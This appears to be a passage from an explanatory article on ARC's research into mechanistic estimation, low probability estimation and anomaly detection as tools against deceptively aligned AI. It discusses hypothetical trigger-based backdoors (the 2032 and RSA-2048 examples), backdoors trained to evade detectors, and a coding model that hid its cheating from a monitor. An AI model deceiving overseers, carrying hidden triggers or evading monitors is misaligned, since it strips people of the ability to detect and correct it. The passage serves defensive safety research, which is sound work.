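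All these comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC hasn't tried to make its program run fast, and it often takes longer than sampling. The theory treats the number of layers as fixed while the width grows, and ARC doesn't know how to match sampling on random networks that are very deep or very narrow.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC invited others to improve on its work through the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it ran with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. Competitors wrote a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average output of every neuron. The score, where lower was better, was the average squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum set for that share. The rules allowed any method, including sampling, though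 the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 68 billion |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 272 billion |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion |

The figures for the first two rounds come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). In every round, the budget was enough to run the network about 65,000 times.

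The leading methods in Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge "tended to be based on variations of sampling" (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). One competitor also wrote that sampling methods "win Phase 1's raw metric", meaning the error before any adjustment for computing (Henry, *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, 2026). The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete.

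In his write-up, produced with help from Claude, Henry also investigates why ARC's method failed. He tested the version that tracks only means, variances and covariances on 40 of the Phase 1 networks, and its squared error was about 39 times that of his own sampling entry. Yet each step was accurate by itself. When he supplied the true means and covariances for the previous layer, the error in the last layer was 52 times smaller than when the algorithm used its own estimates throughout.

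The errors from different steps also interact. Correcting the means at every layer removed nearly all the error, but correcting only the covariances made the final answer worse, because errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling errors in the means. Henry then fitted corrections to the algorithm's own sequence of errors and reduced its squared error about eightfold. His version was still less accurate than sampling, and it needed 4,096 sample runs to measure some of the cumulants, so it wasn't fully mechanistic.

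Whether another strong Phase 1 entry counts as mechanistic depends on the definition. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling. The method passes ARC's rough test for a mechanistic method because it avoids random sampling, but it does not meet Winer's working definition because it still treats the outputs on the chosen inputs as a guide to the rest.

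These results are consistent with the matching sampling principle, under which a good estimator exists but ARC need not have found it. They also fit the paper's warning about depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that when the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. L/n was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 for the four-layer networks on which the method did well. In Phase 2 it was 1/64 again, although the organisers still expected 16 layers to be difficult.

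*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, an August 2026 write-up of an early Phase 2 entry, combines the two approaches, with a 75% weight on a form of covariance propagation and 25% on sampling. It reports an error about 25% below its baseline on 100 public networks. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the winners were due on 15 November, according to a competitor's post on AIcrowd's forum.

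A separate prize rewards ideas. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour novel mechanistic methods over entries that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants, even if those entries score better.

### Small trained networks

All these results are for random networks, which need no advice because training hasn't added any structure. ARC compares random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, and trained networks to the much harder second step. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders would miss them. ARC hopes that advice could specify which ones to track, and that a program could update the advice each time training adjusts the weights.

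In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on one such case, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the weights after that layer. The advice consists of tables of numbers that describe the network as a polynomial, and ARC believes it can build them up during training. The algorithm must then sum an infinite series based on the tables. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, the algorithm has time to do this by brute force. ARC was still looking for a faster method for layers that are large but not that wide.

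The other evidence comes from AlgZoo, the collection that includes the ten-weight network. ARC has focused on the networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then pick out the position of the second largest. For three of them, ARC compared its analyses with sampling.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Much more efficient |
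| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

For the smallest network, a handful of operations gave the accuracy to within one part in 13,000. Reaching that precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. The 32-weight network has too many cases to go through efficiently one by one, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number.

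In the 432-weight network, the researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent number. This was enough to design a larger, 99% accurate network by hand. But most of the remaining neurons have too many connections to analyse this way, and small errors in the descriptions add up. The researchers couldn't use what they had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. Running the network on 1,000 random lists would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, and ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic method matched this kind of performance.

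A close estimate for one network could be luck, so ARC wants any method to match sampling on average across networks. It suggests testing the method on networks of the same design trained from several seeds or, with less computation, on many copies of one network with random noise added to the weights. ARC used noisy copies to test its analysis of the 32-weight network.

People worked out the explanations of the two smaller networks by hand and could follow them. These explanations show that a mechanistic estimate can compete with sampling on a trained network, but they don't yet show that an algorithm can do this with advice that nobody has read.

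## Can an unread explanation reveal deception?

A deceptively aligned model would pass its tests, so a developer who judged it by samples of its behavior would see nothing wrong. ARC hopes an explanation that only an algorithm can read could still expose such a model. In low probability estimation, the algorithm uses the explanation to estimate how often the model does something too rare to show up in samples. In mechanistic anomaly detection, it uses the explanation to flag an output the model produced by an unusual mechanism.

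### Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

Estimating how often a model causes a catastrophe requires a definition of catastrophe. ARC would use a catastrophe detector, a program C that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. C might consist of several copies of a strong language model that investigate each output at length. The probability of a catastrophe is then the average of C(M(x)), where M is the model and the inputs x are drawn from a distribution D.

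One program would then search for a distribution D that makes this number as high as possible, while another would adjust the model's weights to lower it. If the programs estimated the number by sampling, they would nearly always get zero, and training would have nothing to reduce.

An estimate that uses the model's structure doesn't have this problem. In ARC's example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the 10⁻¹⁸ chance that all three hold. Training could also halve the estimate by making any one of the conditions half as common, even if nobody had ever seen all three hold at once.

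Such tiny probabilities matter because a failure that is rare in testing can become common later. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. To catch such a model, a developer could estimate its probability of causing a catastrophe on a very wide distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model might meet after release. If one input in a billion makes the model act as though it is 2032, the estimate should be around one in a billion. In 2032 itself, the true probability would be close to one. The definition of a catastrophe also has to be strict enough that a harmless model would never meet it by accident, because such accidents would hide the deliberate failures.

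### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a transformer's top choice for the next token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to measure the probabilities directly, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed these tokens.

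Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution whose inputs produce the token more often, then weights each success to correct for the change. If an input has a probability of one in a billion under the original distribution and one in a thousand under the new one, a success on that input counts as a millionth of a success. Wu and Hilton tried one version that adjusts each position in the input separately, and another that moves from input to input by changing one token at a time, which lets it find combinations of tokens that work together.

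Quadratic logit decomposition estimates the probability of the token without requiring an input that produces it. The method records the model's last internal state before the output on 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. Under the presumption of independence, it then combines every first part with every second part to make 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the token. A cruder method fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

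Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.40, and one ten times too low scores 6.70.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
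| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, wandering search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The method closest to ARC's ideas did better than guessing but worse than searching for examples. With many more samples it improved, then levelled off at a score still worse than importance sampling's, which means the two parts of the internal state weren't really independent. *Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes the paper as a negative result for ARC's methods.

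Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because a search can fail completely. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but we can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of getting that string at 2⁻²⁵⁶. The two approaches would also help training in different ways. Lowering an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause a failure and train the model on them. If an estimate didn't depend on finding such inputs, developers could train the model to lower it even when they can't find any.

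### What the choice of score changes

The scores in the table include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted to each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. They needed the correction because many of the estimates were zero, where the score is undefined. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

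They also added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts from a distribution fitted to the model's internal states, keeps the states that come closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If half the states pass each stage, 30 stages correspond to a probability of about one in a billion.

When Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low estimates about equally, this method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When they penalised low estimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, for which importance sampling often returned zero. A company deciding whether to release a model might well prefer a method that overestimates, but if the method overestimates for every model,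 it would be little help in choosing between them.

The true probabilities are themselves uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu used the same three small models, with each input token independent of the others and a single token as the rare event. A real catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of actions.

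Both quadratic logit decomposition and the staged method estimate the distribution of internal states from ordinary inputs, then assume that rare states follow it too. This breaks ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A model whose behaviour changes in 2032 might have ordinary internal states until then. ARC's estimates for wide random networks do obey the rule, but those networks are untrained, so they have no learned behaviour that could be hidden.

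### Real prompts and hidden triggers

Matolcsi doubts that low probability estimation can work on real inputs, even with a good explanation of the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight of every trillion prompts. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue and unnecessary. If the three properties always occurred together, the true rate would be 25 million times higher. The model's weights may contain no information about how often the properties occur together, because that depends on the people who use the model.

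By Matolcsi's account, ARC replied that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that unkind prompts tend to be untrue, the explanation should include that, and if it hasn't, ARC doesn't need to know it. He found this reasonable but thought it left little hope of predicting misbehaviour that the model itself doesn't expect. He also spent a year at ARC without understanding what "as well as the model does" meant. On one reading, a scheming model has its own estimate of the probability that it will see the signal to attack, and ARC only has to extract that number. But this raises the vault problem again, because ARC would need a way of extracting a model's knowledge.

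People could instead try to reduce the estimate in training, without relying on its exact value. Matolcsi thought this promising for simpler tools. One of his objections to ARC's ambitious version is an example he credits to Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. The model can recognise the correct factors by multiplying them, and one day people will have computers that can find them. Until then, nobody can deliberately include them in a test. If the test inputs contain random guesses at a 1,024-bit factor, about one guess in 10³⁰⁸ will be right. Even a perfect estimate of the resulting danger would be too small to influence training, and the errors in a real estimate would be vastly larger. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts the objection and believes it will need more sophisticated methods, but had not proposed any when he wrote.

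A good estimate is also only as useful as the catastrophe detector. ARC acknowledges that if the model were smarter than the detector, it could find catastrophic outputs that look harmless. The estimate would then accurately predict how often the detector returns 1, but not how often something terrible happens. ARC believes its research can solve this problem too, possibly through anomaly detection. An algorithm would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons, as well as whether it looks good at all.

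### Checking for the usual reasons

In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) compares the approach to interpretability, but says it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. People also don't have to know in advance what bad behaviour would look like, a possibility that Filan (2023) explored in an interview with Mark Xu, who co-wrote the vault report. They do need a set of cases they trust and an explanation of what the model does in those cases.

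In the vault, the trusted cases are plans after which the camera showed a diamond and the diamond was almost always there. Suppose an algorithm has found an explanation that contains four reasons for this:

| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| Locked doors stop the thief | 9.94% |
| The thief slips on the stairs | 0.05% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% |

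The owner can't read the explanation, so the owner doesn't know which reasons are bad. But the owner chose the trusted cases carefully and is confident that bad reasons account for less than 0.1% of them. ARC's proposal turns this confidence into a test:

1. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it covers at least 99.9% of the trusted cases.
2. For a new plan, look for the plausibly good set that does least to explain why the diamond appears safe.
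3. If that set fails to explain it, reject the plan.

The algorithm accepts a plan that relies on locked doors, because any set of reasons without the locked doors covers at most 90.06% of the trusted cases. It can reject a plan that tampers with the camera without being given a definition of tampering, because the other three reasons cover 99.99% of those cases.

The test also rejects a plan that works because the thief slips on the stairs, a harmless reason that is too rare to count as usual. ARC considers such false alarms manageable. The owner could choose the trusted cases more carefully and lower the 0.1% limit, or ask for plans that use the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions.

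The method works only if the reasons behave like separate terms in a sum. If an algorithm could define a reason as "every case except this one", it could always find a plausibly good set that leaves out the new plan, so it would reject every new plan.

### False alarms on harmless novelty

The test has a more serious problem when the system protects the diamond in a new way. If nobody tried to steal it in any of the trusted cases, a clever defence against a thief is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the test rejects both. ARC recognised this in 2022 but argued that the method could still be useful, since a system can do things no person could while relying on familiar mechanisms. For deceptive alignment, it might be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people supervise them closely.

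ARC also suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a clever defence keeps the diamond in place, the diamond causes both the right image and the right weight, so it also explains why the two sensors agree. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the diamond's presence explains neither reading. The algorithm would look for a plausibly good explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little of their agreement as possible. With the clever defence, any explanation of the readings would also explain their agreement, whereas with tampering the agreement could be left unexplained, so the algorithm would reject only the tampering plan. ARC set this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

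*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes a stranger case, in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to lift the diamond and the AI system builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this but exclude tampering. He expected false alarms even when a thief used a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. Without a working algorithm, he wasn't sure the disagreement meant anything.

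ARC's answer at the time relied on tampering being fragile. If we delete half the steps of an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If the plan tampers with the cameras, the same deletion may leave one camera showing a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. An algorithm could therefore delete parts of a plan and check whether the predicted footage still makes sense.

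Matolcsi liked the idea but listed several problems with it. The number of possible deletions doubles with every step, so a plan with 20 steps has more than a million, though he thought an efficient search might get around this. If a system hires people to do the tampering, its plan mostly succeeds or fails as a whole. If the robber is trying to tamper with the cameras, an honest system has to defend each of them. Deleting half of its defences would produce contradictory footage, and the algorithm would reject an honest plan. ARC had no solution to this last problem.

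ARC often studied an easier version, in which a slow but trusted model gives the right answers and a fast, untrusted model has learned to match them. An anomaly is then a case where the two would disagree, and the algorithm has to detect it without running the slow model. Matolcsi was pessimistic about this too. The slow model could be a program that works through every possible continuation of a chess game, and the fast one could be a network that plays well without searching ahead. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the exhaustive search.

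Matolcsi's objection about deceptive alignment concerns the word "usual". ARC hopes that a model's honest answers in training and its later betrayal come from different mechanisms. Matolcsi pointed out that a schemer might behave well during training and attack afterwards for a single reason, to gain power in the long run. On a broad definition of "the usual reason", the attack would then not be an anomaly. A narrow definition would catch the attack but also produce more false alarms.

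### Tests on planted behaviours

Researchers can test anomaly detectors on models in which they have planted unusual behaviour. ARC recommended starting with backdoors, where the detector has to recognise inputs containing the trigger as they arrive. This is much easier than finding out in advance whether a model has a backdoor.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) covers less obvious cases. It tests models that have a normal mode and a quirky one. Their answers depend on the input in both modes, so checking for one strange output isn't enough. The researchers tried many ways of comparing a model's internal features on new inputs with those on trusted ones. The detectors separated the two modes well on some tasks but not on others.

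*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports much better results on language models with backdoors. It scores each detector by the probability that it ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. For a simple trigger, the paper's new method and others that look for patterns in internal activity all scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. In another test, the new method scored between 0.987 and 0.992 at every stage of training.

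The most relevant result for deception comes from a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Earlier researchers had shown that a developer can defeat detectors based on internal activity by penalising the model, while it learns the backdoor, for differences between its activity on triggered and ordinary inputs. The new method doesn't rely on patterns of activity, and it detected this backdoor perfectly. But the backdoor was designed to evade a different kind of detector, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would work on a model trained specifically to evade the new method.

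None of these detectors uses a heuristic explanation of the kind ARC wants, but they show that some changes of mechanism leave traces that a program can find even if no person understands them. A planted backdoor may leave clearer traces than a plan that a model developed in its ordinary reasoning. In 2022 ARC also proposed harder tests in which nothing is planted. For example, when a character in a story gives a wrong answer, a good detector should be able to tell whether the model doesn't know the right answer or has worked out that the character wouldn't know it.

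In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer writes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for one. He says that anomaly detection would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but that he can't begin to explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set it aside, and he lists it as optional for ARC's plan. In *MAD Agenda*, an independent researcher proposes concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

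### What people learn from an alarm they can't read

Suppose an anomaly detector rejects one of the vault's plans. The owner learns that the reasons behind the trusted cases don't fully account for the diamond appearing safe this time. The cause may be tampering, a new kind of defence or a thief's accidental fall. The owner can choose another plan, which is easy if there are plenty of others. ARC suggests that a developer whose model triggers an alarm could shut it down and retrain it on that case. It concedes that this may not be enough if shutting the model down would cause a catastrophe, or if people can't judge the case even after the detector flags it.

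An alarm is also less likely to be real when the danger is rare. If a detector catches 99% of dangerous outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one output in a million is dangerous, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. People who can't read the reason for an alarm can't quickly tell whether it is real, and they may stop checking after a few thousand false ones.

A high estimate of the probability of catastrophe gives people even less to examine. Importance sampling finds inputs on which the model fails, and anyone can check one by running the model on it. ARC wants estimates that work even when nobody has found such an input. People could still search for one, but finding nothing wouldn't rule out the danger, because the input might be well hidden, as with the hash. They would have to decide whether to trust the estimator even though the model had behaved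 well in every test.

They could instead train the model until the estimate fell. But the estimate would fall whether the model became safer or its weights changed in a way that made the estimator miss the danger. OpenAI's coding model similarly learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when a model is trained to lower the estimate, but nobody has built one for a trained language model.

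An alarm could be more useful if it indicated where to look. The algorithm could list the parts of the network that the usual explanation does not cover, and people could study those parts with the methods that Lindsey and colleagues used on Haiku. Those methods still fail on most prompts, but people would only have to understand one suspicious output rather than the whole model.
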